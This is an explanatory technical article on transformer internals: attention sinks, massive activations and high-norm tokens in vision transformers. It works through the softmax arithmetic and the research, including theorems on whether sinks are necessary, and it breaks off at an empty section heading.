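# Attention sinks, register tokens and massive activations as tests of what transformer architecture makes necessary

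## How attention works and what the three anomalies look like

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and repeatedly updates a vector describing each token using information from the others. Nearly all large language models are transformers, and so are many image encoders. Trained transformers tend to show three numerical anomalies. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many positions regardless of its content. In a language model, it is usually the first token of the text. A massive activation is a single internal value hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. A high-norm token is an image patch whose vector is far longer than those of other patches. These anomalies appear during training rather than by design. Researchers disagree about whether the architecture makes them necessary,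 and much of the disagreement is about a few lines of arithmetic.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. An image model cuts the picture into a grid of patches and treats each patch as a token. The network turns each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, called its hidden state. Each of the $d$ coordinates is a channel, and a token's value in a channel is an activation.

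The hidden states pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on every position separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to what is already there. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, with one row of $H$ per token and $F_i$ for the $i$-th block,

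$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i)).$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. Since blocks only add to it, a huge number added by one block persists until a later block adds its opposite. The formula also shows the pre-norm layout, now standard in language models, in which each block normalises its input but not its output.

RMSNorm comes from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*. The older layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and then rescales the vector. Zhang and Sennrich dropped the subtraction, and on several tasks their version performed comparably while running 7% to 64% faster. For a hidden state $h$,

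$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2 + \epsilon}},$$

where $g_j$ is a learned gain for channel $j$ and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving the gain aside, no entry of the result can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ in size. Take a vector of 4,096 channels with one entry of 2,600, one of −1,500 and the rest around 0.2. Its root mean square is about 47, so the two large entries come out at roughly 55 and −32 and all the others at about 0.004. The next block therefore never receives the raw 2,600. It receives a vector of moderate size in which two channels hold practically everything.

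The attention formula is older than any of this and goes back to the paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, which turn every normalised hidden state into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with each key, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$, and gets a score $s_{ij}$ for every position $j$. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

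$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j.$$

For all positions at once this is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V.$$

The matrix $M$ is the causal mask of language models that generate text from left to right. It adds $-\infty$ to the score of every later position, and since $e^{-\infty}=0$, no token receives information from the tokens after it. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly one. It is also the only token that every position can attend to. Vision transformers normally have no such mask, so every patch can attend to every other.

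Each row of attention weights sums to one, whatever the scores are. Suppose a query's scores against three keys are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 4), the output is about (1.03, 0.85). If all three scores are ten lower, at −8, −9 and −10, as if the query matched every key badly, the common factor $e^{-10}$ cancels and the weights and output stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and a head's weights still sum to one when its query matches nothing.

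The feed-forward block has no softmax. In the Llama family of open-weight models from Meta, whose design many other developers have followed, it computes

$$F(h) = W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\mathrm{gate}}h)\odot W_{\mathrm{up}}h\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Two functions of the same input multiply each other here, so the output can grow with the square of the input.

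### Attention on the first token

The attention sink got its name in 2023. According to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, the discovery began when an intern at Meta tried to make language models handle conversations longer than their training texts. Dropping the oldest tokens was the obvious way to save memory, but dropping the very first ones ruined the predictions. The intern took the word "sink" from graph theory, where it means a node with incoming edges but no outgoing ones.

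The published account followed that September, when Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B over 256 sentences of 16 tokens each. Recent tokens drew the most attention in the two lowest layers, but in every layer above those, heads attended heavily to the first token. The content of the opening tokens seemed not to matter much. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, the attention stayed on those positions. Researchers working on BERT, an earlier language model that reads in both directions, had already noticed a surprising amount of attention on full stops and on the marker that separates two text segments.

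Attention maps make the pattern obvious to the eye, but a model can have a thousand heads, and comparing models takes a number. The usual one comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For a text of $T$ tokens, they average the weight that token $k$ receives in one head from itself and all later positions,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} a_{ik},$$

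and then count the share of heads, over all layers, in which $\alpha_k$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. That share is the sink ratio. They set $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $T = 64$ and look mostly at $k=1$. For comparison, a head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give the first token an average of about 0.07 at that length, so the threshold asks for roughly four times an even share. It is a convention all the same. Gu and colleagues concede that no principle singles out a best value, and the ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, which is why they hold the length fixed.

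Their measurements on four models, for the first token, run as follows.

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The random-token column matters most for the definition of a sink. A head could attend to an opening word because the word is informative, and the sink ratio alone does not distinguish that case from a true sink. Using random strings removes most of this ambiguity. The zeros in the last column arise because position enters the Mistral and LLaMA models only through the comparison of queries with keys, so a run of identical tokens produces identical hidden states and nothing sets the first apart. The same team also found sinks in Pythia-14M, which has only 14 million parameters, so a model does not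 have to be large to have them. In small models that the team trained itself, the sink appeared between the 1,000th and 2,000th training step.

Figures based on other definitions of a sink are not comparable with those above. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives a rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds some multiple $\tau$ of the average token's total. It cites 1,000 as a value in use for $\tau$. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so the average total is always one, and no token in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens could pass. With that threshold, the rule would find no sinks in the 64-token texts used for the table above.

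### A few enormous numbers

Sun, Chen and colleagues named massive activations in February 2024, in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They looked at hidden states rather than attention and found a handful of values far larger than the rest. Their criterion, which they call loose, has become the usual one. It counts an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. For each of three models, the table gives the three largest magnitudes in a hidden state and the places where massive activations occur.

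| Model | Three largest | Median | Channels | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | the first token; the first full stop or line break |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | the first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | the first token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" |

In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a short sentence's hidden states are massive. They also barely vary between texts. Over 100 long texts, the largest had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, whereas ordinary activations in the same model vary by more than their mean. Massive activations appear all at once in the output of the second layer, stay nearly constant up to layer 30, and then shrink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports the same rise, plateau and fall in newer Llama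 and Qwen models.

Massive activations are easy to confuse with "outlier features", a long-standing problem for engineers who compress models to low-precision numbers. An outlier feature is a whole channel that has high values for many tokens, whereas a massive activation occurs in one channel at one token. When Sun and colleagues applied the standard test for outlier features to LLaMA2-7B and 13B, it identified 10 and 25 channels respectively, none of which had massive activations.

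Position matters far more than meaning here too. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes placing every token in a model's vocabulary, one at a time, at the start of the input. In seven Llama and Qwen models, between 98.4% and 99.93% of tokens developed massive activations there, but the same tokens rarely did so later in the input. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data.

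Massive activations and attention sinks clearly overlap. In LLaMA2-7B, attention from the third layer on falls mostly on the two tokens that carry massive activations. Scores toward those two tokens are only slightly positive, but scores between other pairs are largely negative, so softmax gives the two tokens most of the weight. For example, with scores of 1, −3 and −4, the first key gets about 98% of the weight. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than those of other tokens, while its key has a much smaller one. The first token still gets high scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Massive activations therefore do not simply carry over into large attention scores, and whether they are necessary for the sink at all is a separate question.

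Newer models still have massive activations. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found them in all six models it examined, which range from 1 to 32 billion parameters and come from the LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. In LLaMA-3.2-1B they reach about 400, even on a string of five random tokens. Their size varies widely between models. In LLaMA2-70B they exceed 15,000, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) recounts that activations in Google's Gemma 3 overflowed the 16-bit number format common in deployment, which ends near 65,500, and became infinities. Studies that train models to compare designs therefore tend to report the largest activation magnitude alongside the sink ratio.

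### Bright patches in image models

Researchers reported the third anomaly in the same month as the first. DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta that learns without labels, performed well on most tasks but worse than expected with LOST, a method that finds objects from an encoder's internal features. Its predecessor, DINO, had worked well with LOST. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the problem to a few patches that appeared as bright specks in attention maps, often in plain background such as sky or wall.

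These patches differ from the others in the length, or norm, of their final vector, $\lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j h_j^2}$. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patches had norms between 0 and 100, while a separate cluster had norms roughly ten times the usual size. Darcet and colleagues set the cut-off at 150 by hand and counted 2.37% of patches above it. A cut-off is reasonable because the norms form two clusters, but its value would have to be chosen again for another network.

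High-norm patches begin to separate from the rest around layer 15 of 40. They emerge only after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. At the input they closely resemble their neighbours, so the network can discard their contents with little loss of information about the image. The team saw similar artefacts in OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and in DeiT-III, which learns from labelled images, but not in the original DINO. They could not determine which aspect of training was responsible. To remedy the artefacts, they added register tokens, which are extra inputs with no image content.

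A patch's high norm does not show whether it contains massive activations. A single activation above 150 puts the norm over the threshold, but so do 1,536 unremarkable activations of size 4. Sun and colleagues examined individual activations in the large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 and found fewer than four outsized ones per image, in fixed channels but on patches that changed from image to image. In those two models, high-norm patches and massive activations therefore seem to be largely the same phenomenon. A third encoder, MAE, had no massive activations. Its channel 927 was large for every token, which the definition excludes.

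Researchers have since found these anomalies in models very different from those where they were first seen. The survey by Su and colleagues lists sinks in mixture-of-experts language models, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward networks, and in models that combine text with images, where some background patches attract attention regardless of the question about the image. Diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have high-norm tokens in their middle layers. Diffusion language models also have sinks, but their positions change as the model generates text.

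### What is in dispute

Three explanations differ on whether a transformer needs these anomalies to work or merely tends to acquire them. The first is that softmax forces them. A head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing to add, so training produces a harmless place to put that attention, and the head outputs roughly zero. The second is that they are learned algorithms that do something useful, such as limiting how far information spreads between tokens. The third is that they are by-products of normalisation and the optimiser, and that a different training recipe would avoid them with little or no harm to the model. The three anomalies may have different explanations, and more than one cause may be at work in the same model.

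All three accounts predict roughly the same attention maps, so observing finished models will not decide between them. The evidence that separates them comes from three kinds of intervention. In architectural removal, researchers train a new model whose changed computation no longer produces the anomaly. In training-time suppression, they keep the architecture and discourage the anomaly with a penalty, clipping or a different optimiser. In post-hoc ablation, they delete or overwrite the anomaly in a trained model.

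## The view that softmax forces attention sinks

An attention head is useful only for some inputs. A head that links pronouns to names, for example, has nothing to contribute at a comma, so its best output there is zero, which leaves the residual stream unchanged. Softmax offers no direct way to perform this null operation because the attention weights must sum to one. The output can still be close to zero if nearly all the weight goes to one token whose value vector is close to zero. In a causal language model, the first token can serve this purpose for every position. On this view, an attention sink is a token used in this way. Su and colleagues describe this explanation as widely discussed.

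### The size of the scores

Suppose a query sees $n$ keys, and one of them scores $\Delta$ higher than the others, which all tie. The weight on that key is

$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{(n-1)\,w}{1-w}.$$

With 1,000 keys, giving one key 99% of the weight requires its score to exceed the others by $\ln(999 \times 99)$, about 11.5, if the others all score the same. Ten times as many keys add another 2.3 to this gap, and so does raising the weight from 99% to 99.9%. A weight of exactly 100% would need an infinite gap. For 128-dimensional keys, a score gap of 11.5 is a gap of about 130 in the dot products before scaling.

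If the favoured token's value is zero, the output is only the remaining 1% of weight times the average of the other values. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a converse. If a head puts at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight on token $s$, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, then

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

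With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and an output of exactly zero, the sink token's value vector can be at most about 1% as long as the longest value vector. The lemma therefore shows that a sink performing a null operation must have a small value vector. It doesn't establish whether a null operation needs a sink, because it assumes one from the start.

Many sinks fit this description. In trained image encoders, Fesser and colleagues found a group of sinks with values less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting those values to zero barely affected the final patch vectors, but replacing them with an ordinary token's value disrupted the vectors. Other sinks in the same encoders had values of normal length and broadcast information by adding the same vector to many tokens. The null-operation account therefore cannot explain every sink. Short values may still carry information, too. *On the Nature of Attention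 Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that sink values in models with several kinds of input are short but structured, and that strengthening the part of each head's output that lies along the sink's value improved performance.

The arithmetic also explains why deleting the first tokens from memory ruined language models' predictions. MIT HAN Lab attributes the failure to the loss of a large part of the softmax denominator. If the sink holds 99% of a head's weight, deleting it multiplies every other weight by 100. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds a full-sized average of the remaining tokens.

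### From null operations to outliers

The best-known early version of the argument appeared in *Quantizable Transformers* in June 2023, three months before attention sinks were named. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) wanted to run transformers with 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 values. A single huge activation makes this very hard. If 256 evenly spaced levels have to cover everything from −735 to 735, they are almost 6 apart, and every activation between about −2.9 and 2.9 rounds to zero.

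They began with BERT and counted as an outlier any activation more than six standard deviations from the mean, a looser criterion than the one for massive activations. In two of the last layers, the outliers occurred in only a few channels, and more than 97% of them coincided with full stops, commas and the marker that separates text segments. The channel with the most outliers belonged to the third attention head, which put almost all its attention on these same delimiters, and their value vectors were small. In an image model, the outliers fell on background patches, which also had smaller value vectors than other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT.

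Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that a head performs a null operation by concentrating its attention on uninformative tokens with small values, which requires a wide gap between scores. In their account, layer normalisation rescales hidden states before they produce those scores, so the preceding feed-forward block has to output an enormous outlier for enough of it to survive the rescaling. Because softmax never reaches exactly zero, widening the gap always helps training a little, so the outliers keep growing. This incentive never disappears, but it shrinks quickly. In the example with tied scores, the weight left on the other keys falls at a rate of $w(1-w)$ as the gap widens, which is 0.0099 at a weight of 99% and 0.001 at 99.9%.

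If the chain is right, a head that can reach zero without large scores should not need outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues trained models with two such designs. One multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 computed from the hidden state, an early form of the gates now found in some large models. The other is a clipped softmax, which stretches the weights and cuts them off:

$$\mathrm{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\mathrm{softmax}(s)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \gamma \le 0,\; \zeta \ge 1.$$

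With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. The BERT models trained on texts of at most 128 tokens, and attention spread evenly over 128 tokens gives each a weight of about 0.008. A head that attends evenly to a text of that length therefore outputs exactly zero, without a sink or large scores. Clipping thus removes the requirement that the weights sum to one, in addition to permitting exact zeros.

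Smaller experiments fit this reading. With $\gamma = -0.003$, the cut-off falls below the even share, and the largest activation was 688, compared with 735 for ordinary softmax. With $\gamma = -0.03$, it fell to 20. Letting attention weights reach exactly one but not exactly zero made no difference. The main results below are for models with 22 to 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

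| Model and measure | Attention | Full precision | Largest activation | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | Softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |
| OPT, perplexity | Softmax | 15.84 | 340 | 21.18 |
| | Clipped | 16.29 | 63.2 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 16.02 |
| ViT, accuracy | Softmax | 80.75% | 359 | 69.24% |
| | Clipped | 80.89% | 73.7 | 79.77% |
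| | Gated | 81.01% | 79.8 | 79.82% |

The exception is clipped softmax on OPT, a left-to-right language model. Its largest activation shrank, but its 8-bit perplexity rose and extreme values made up more of the distribution. Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. The causal mask may be part of the reason. A head at the tenth position can attend to only ten tokens, so an even share is 0.1. That is far above a cut-off suited to long texts, so the head cannot bring its attention weights to zero by attending evenly. Gating avoids this problem, and it also helped OPT models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In the larger one it reduced 8-bit perplexity from 990 to 30, still far from the 12.2 the same model reached at full precision.

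This is good evidence that null operations and outliers are linked, but weaker evidence about sinks, because the study measured activations and not how many heads had a sink. It also can't establish that softmax makes outliers or sinks necessary. Models use an easier way to reach zero when they are given one, but ordinary softmax models might have had other ways that training happened not to find.

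### A task that cannot do without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention forces sinks in one artificial task. The task is modeled on the behavior of heads in real language models that act on particular inputs and otherwise attend to the first token.

Each input is a sequence of $L$ vectors with $n$ coordinates. The first vector is a beginning-of-sequence marker, or BOS, with a 1 in coordinate 1 and zeros elsewhere. One later vector, at a random position $j$, is the trigger and has a 1 in coordinate 2. All the others have a 1 in coordinate 3. Every vector except BOS has random values from coordinate 4 on. The model must output zero at every position except the trigger, where it must output the mean of the vectors from position 2 through the trigger. For example, if position 2 holds an ordinary token (0, 0, 1,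 0.4, −0.2) and position 3 holds the trigger (0, 1, 0, 0.2, 0.6), the correct output at the trigger is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

The loss is the largest error at any position of any possible input:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \sup_{(x,y)}\;\max_{i}\;\lVert y^{(i)} - f(x)^{(i)} \rVert_2.$$

This is stricter than the average loss that training normally minimises, since one bad input counts in full however rare it is.

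The single-layer theorem concerns a model with one softmax head. It applies to any tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, any length of at least 4, any number of coordinates from 5 up, and any content distribution with bounded density. For each such choice, there is some $\eta > 0$ such that in every model with loss of at most $\eta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every position other than the trigger gives BOS a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$. This sink appears however the model was trained.

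The multi-layer theorem is much weaker. It covers a stack of $D$ such layers and inputs whose trigger is at position 3 or later. If the loss is small enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, some ordinary position in some layer gives BOS a weight of at least $1-\varepsilon$.

### The proof

Let $V$ be the matrix that combines the head's value and output maps. Because of the causal mask, position 1 can attend only to itself, so its output is $V$ applied to BOS. The task's correct output there is zero, so $V$ must map BOS to a near-zero vector, with norm at most $\eta$.

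When a single ordinary token $z$ follows BOS, the output at position 2 must also be near zero. BOS contributes almost nothing, so the weight on $z$ times the length of $Vz$ is at most $2\eta$. Adding keys to a softmax can only lower the weight on the keys already there, so similar bounds hold in longer sequences, with $4\eta$ as the worst case. Each ordinary token's contribution must therefore be small by itself. The contributions can't be large and cancel each other, because every ordinary token can also appear in a short sequence with nothing to cancel it.

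Suppose there is no sink. Then some ordinary tokens $z$ receive a weight of at least some constant $\gamma$, and for those tokens $Vz$ has length at most $4\eta/\gamma$. As $\eta$ shrinks, $V$ maps these tokens closer to zero. Because the content is random with bounded density, they must include two that differ in only one content coordinate, and by a fixed amount. Place each in turn between BOS and the same trigger. The correct outputs at the trigger differ by half the difference between the two tokens. But $V$ maps both tokens close to zero, so the model's output is close to a multiple of $V$ applied to the trigger, and the two outputs can differ noticeably only along that direction. With two content coordinates to choose from, at least one points substantially away from it, and the model gets the answer wrong. The theorem requires five coordinates because this argument needs two for content.

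So the same value map would have to erase the content at ordinary positions and preserve it at the trigger. The model can avoid this conflict only if ordinary positions put their attention weight on BOS.

A head without normalisation escapes. Ran-Milo replaces softmax with ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, and divides by the number of visible tokens other than BOS. The score from position $i$ to position $k$ can then be

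$$s_{ik} = x^{(i)}_2\big(x^{(k)}_2 + x^{(k)}_3\big).$$

The first factor is zero unless position $i$ is the trigger, so ordinary positions attend to nothing and output zero. At the trigger, every token except BOS scores 1, and the head returns their mean. The loss is zero and no position attends to BOS. The division is needed because ReLU attention cannot compute an average by itself. Ran-Milo notes that it would be unnecessary if the target were a sum, and that similar scaling would not remove the sink from a softmax head.

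The result does not depend on the exponential in softmax. In a footnote, Ran-Milo extends it to any weights whose total never falls below some positive constant, provided that adding a key never raises the weight of an existing one. Off-by-one softmax adds 1 to the denominator, which lets all its weights approach zero together. Their total then has no positive lower bound, so the theorem does not apply.

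Ran-Milo also trained models on sequences of 16 tokens until the largest error in a batch was below 0.01. A single softmax head gave BOS nearly all its attention at ordinary positions, averaged over 1,000 test sequences, with hardly any variation. The ReLU version reached comparable accuracy while giving BOS almost no attention at those positions. Ran-Milo then added residual connections and several heads. With two layers of two heads, every softmax head had a strong sink. With four layers of four heads, most had one, but one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention. None of the ReLU models had sinks.

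### How far the proof reaches

The multi-layer theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Its proof covers only position 2, where the model can see just BOS and one other token, and a single position that attends to BOS is hardly a sink in the usual sense. The proof also weakens quickly with depth. If no layer gives BOS more than 90% of the weight at position 2, then each layer leaves at least 10% on the ordinary token, and at least $0.1^D$ of that token's content gets through $D$ layers. That bound is 0.0001 for four layers and $10^{-32}$ for 32, and the proof reaches a contradiction only if the error is smaller than the bound. A sharper proof might give a better bound, but the sinks in Ran-Milo's four-layer model are an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

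More seriously, the model in the theorems has no feed-forward blocks, residual connections or positional encoding, and only one head per layer. With two heads, the conclusion is false. A counterexample uses heads with opposite value maps, both of which send BOS to zero. At ordinary positions, both heads attend evenly to all tokens, so their outputs cancel exactly. At the trigger, one head scores BOS far below the other tokens and returns approximately their mean, while the other scores BOS far above them and returns almost nothing. With 16 tokens and scores that differ by 10, the sum matches the correct output with an error of less than 0.1% of the length of the longest value vector. No ordinary position attends more to BOS than to any other token.

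A model can also get around the theorem by correcting a head's output later. Ran-Milo's multi-layer proof relies on all content passing through the same product of value matrices. Residual connections break this assumption by letting content skip layers, so one layer can subtract what an earlier layer added. If the head writes to its own channels, a feed-forward block can also correct the output by erasing those channels wherever the trigger's indicator is absent. Both solutions need extra parameters, while a sink needs almost none. This may be why the trained models did not fully adopt them, but it doesn't show that softmax makes sinks necessary.

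Cancellation within a single head is harder to arrange. In *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) object that Ran-Milo's proof assumes that any two tokens that occur together in a text can also occur at positions 2 and 3. This is true of the artificial task but is a strong assumption about language. They prove a more general result that implies Ran-Milo's main theorem. One version of their condition is that all the token vectors in a head's input, except BOS, lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, so no weighted average of them can be zero. If the value map also preserves all the dimensions in which the tokens vary, and BOS has a value of zero, a head can output exactly zero only by attending fully to BOS.

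Súkeník and colleagues checked the condition in GPT-2, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 7B. In the middle layers, every token they measured pointed away from BOS, so they all lie on one side of a plane. This result concerns the output of one head, so it doesn't depend on the blocks around that head. It assumes that the head's output is zero, but the two-head construction shows that a layer can output zero when neither of its heads does.

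Training also seems to favour sinks over cancellation. Fesser and colleagues trained a single head to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and to reproduce all other tokens. In every run they report, the head learned a sink with a value near zero rather than a mixture of values that cancelled.

Real heads may not need to output zero, because a head can also stop passing information between tokens by having each token attend to itself, on the diagonal of the attention matrix. Súkeník and colleagues found at least 40% of the attention on the diagonal in 6% of the heads of GPT-2 medium, 0.6% of those in Llama 3.1-8B and 9.5% of those in Gemma 7B. They attribute the greater number of sinks to a smaller penalty on large weights. In a simplified setting with $T$ tokens after BOS, this penalty grows with $\sqrt{T+1}$ for a sink and with $T+1$ for the diagonal, so at 1,024 tokens in all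 it is 32 times as large for the diagonal. If this is why sinks are so common, softmax keeps their penalty low but does not strictly force them.

The case for necessity is therefore strong for a single head that must sometimes output zero, but much less certain for a whole transformer. The case also does not depend on any one mechanism for producing the sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to a learned query bias, the first feed-forward block's treatment of position, and structure in the key matrix. Models that lack any one of these still develop sinks. Ran-Milo takes this as a sign that training produces something the model needs by whatever route the architecture allows, although a shared bias in training could have the same result.

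Ran-Milo also predicts from the theorem that penalising attention to BOS while keeping softmax should either damage the null operation or make the sink reappear at another position, head or layer. If the penalty removed a model's sinks without relocating them or reducing performance, that would show that the model's heads had not needed sinks to output zero.

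## The view that sinks carry out a learned function

The softmax constraint explains why an idle head must still put its attention somewhere, but not why heads are idle so often. On a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention goes to the first token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that a pattern this common, which arises from training without anyone designing it, must be important to how the model works. That doesn't necessarily follow, since training can also produce patterns that are merely harmless. But they and others have also proposed specific, testable functions for the sink.

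### Active and dormant heads

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) begins with Bigram-Backcopy, a task small enough to follow completely. A model reads characters after a BOS marker and predicts each next character. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "he" is always followed by another "h". Copying requires information from another position, which only attention can supply.

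Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one softmax head and one feed-forward block. The head attended to the previous character at triggers and to BOS everywhere else. BOS had the shortest value vector in the sequence. Deleting the head's output made copying worse than random guessing but left the ordinary predictions intact. Deleting the feed-forward block's output did nearly the reverse. Guo and colleagues call the head active at triggers and dormant elsewhere.

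Guo and colleagues found the same behaviour in Llama 2 7B. One head in layer 16 attends mostly to the sink on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on GitHub code. Setting its output to zero made predictions much worse on code and hardly changed them on Wikipedia. Many heads depend on context in this way, and they picked this one because it is easy to interpret what activates it.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head makes a large update when it attends to the apostrophe and almost none when it attends to BOS. They compare the head to an if-else statement.

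### How training builds the sink

In the Bigram-Backcopy model, both kinds of prediction were nearly as good as possible after 1,000 training steps, but the score for BOS kept rising until about step 100,000, and its value vector kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues attribute this to mutual reinforcement. When BOS has a small value vector, moving attention to it reduces the unwanted contributions of other tokens, so training raises its score. The higher score then increases the damage from any part of the value vector that disturbs the predictions, so training shrinks the vector further.

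They analysed this in a simplified model. At an ordinary character, BOS has score $\alpha$ and value $\beta$, and the other $M$ visible tokens all have score zero. If character $k$ occurs $M_k$ times and its value has size $\xi_k$, the head adds

$$\frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + \sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k}{e^{\alpha}+M}$$

to the model's scores for the next character, where $e_k$ has a 1 for character $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Suppose $\beta$ adds the same number to every character's score, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. The other tokens' contribution then shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\alpha}$ as $\alpha$ grows. Close to the best possible prediction, the excess loss is proportional to the square of this contribution, so the pressure to raise $\alpha$ falls as $e^{-2\alpha}$. The solution is $\alpha \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\ln t$ after training time $t$. Training ten times as long therefore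 adds only about 1.15 to the score.

By contrast, if $\alpha$ is held high, training removes everything from a random initial value vector $\beta$ except its average over characters. What remains has no effect on predictions and, with the task's 64 characters, is about an eighth of the original length.

Surprisingly, the simplified model does not need a sink at all. Guo and colleagues prove that the loss is at its minimum for any $\alpha$, large or small, if

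$$\beta = c\,\mathbf{1} - e^{-\alpha}\sum_k M_k\,\xi_k\,e_k,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $c$ is any number. The value of BOS then cancels the other tokens' contributions exactly. But this works only because the simplified model assumes that the character counts $M_k$ never change. In real sequences they change at every position, so no fixed $\beta$ can cancel them all, and a higher $\alpha$ reduces whatever error is left. This is probably why the trained models ended up with high scores for BOS.

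Guo and colleagues also varied the attention function and the optimiser. With ReLU attention instead of softmax, the model learned both rules within about 200 steps, and BOS did not gain a high attention score or have its value vector shrink. In three-layer softmax models trained with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, BOS became a sink and its hidden state grew very large. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the sink remained but the hidden state stayed moderate. A head can therefore learn to be dormant without massive activations, at least in this task.

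Guo and colleagues also followed the language model OLMo-7B through its training. In layer 24, the sink tokens' share of attention quickly rose above 90%. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, their scores rose roughly logarithmically and their values shrank, much as in the small task. This evidence comes mainly from one layer and one pair of short sentences, but it suggests that the same process occurs in a real language model.

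### Limiting the spread of information

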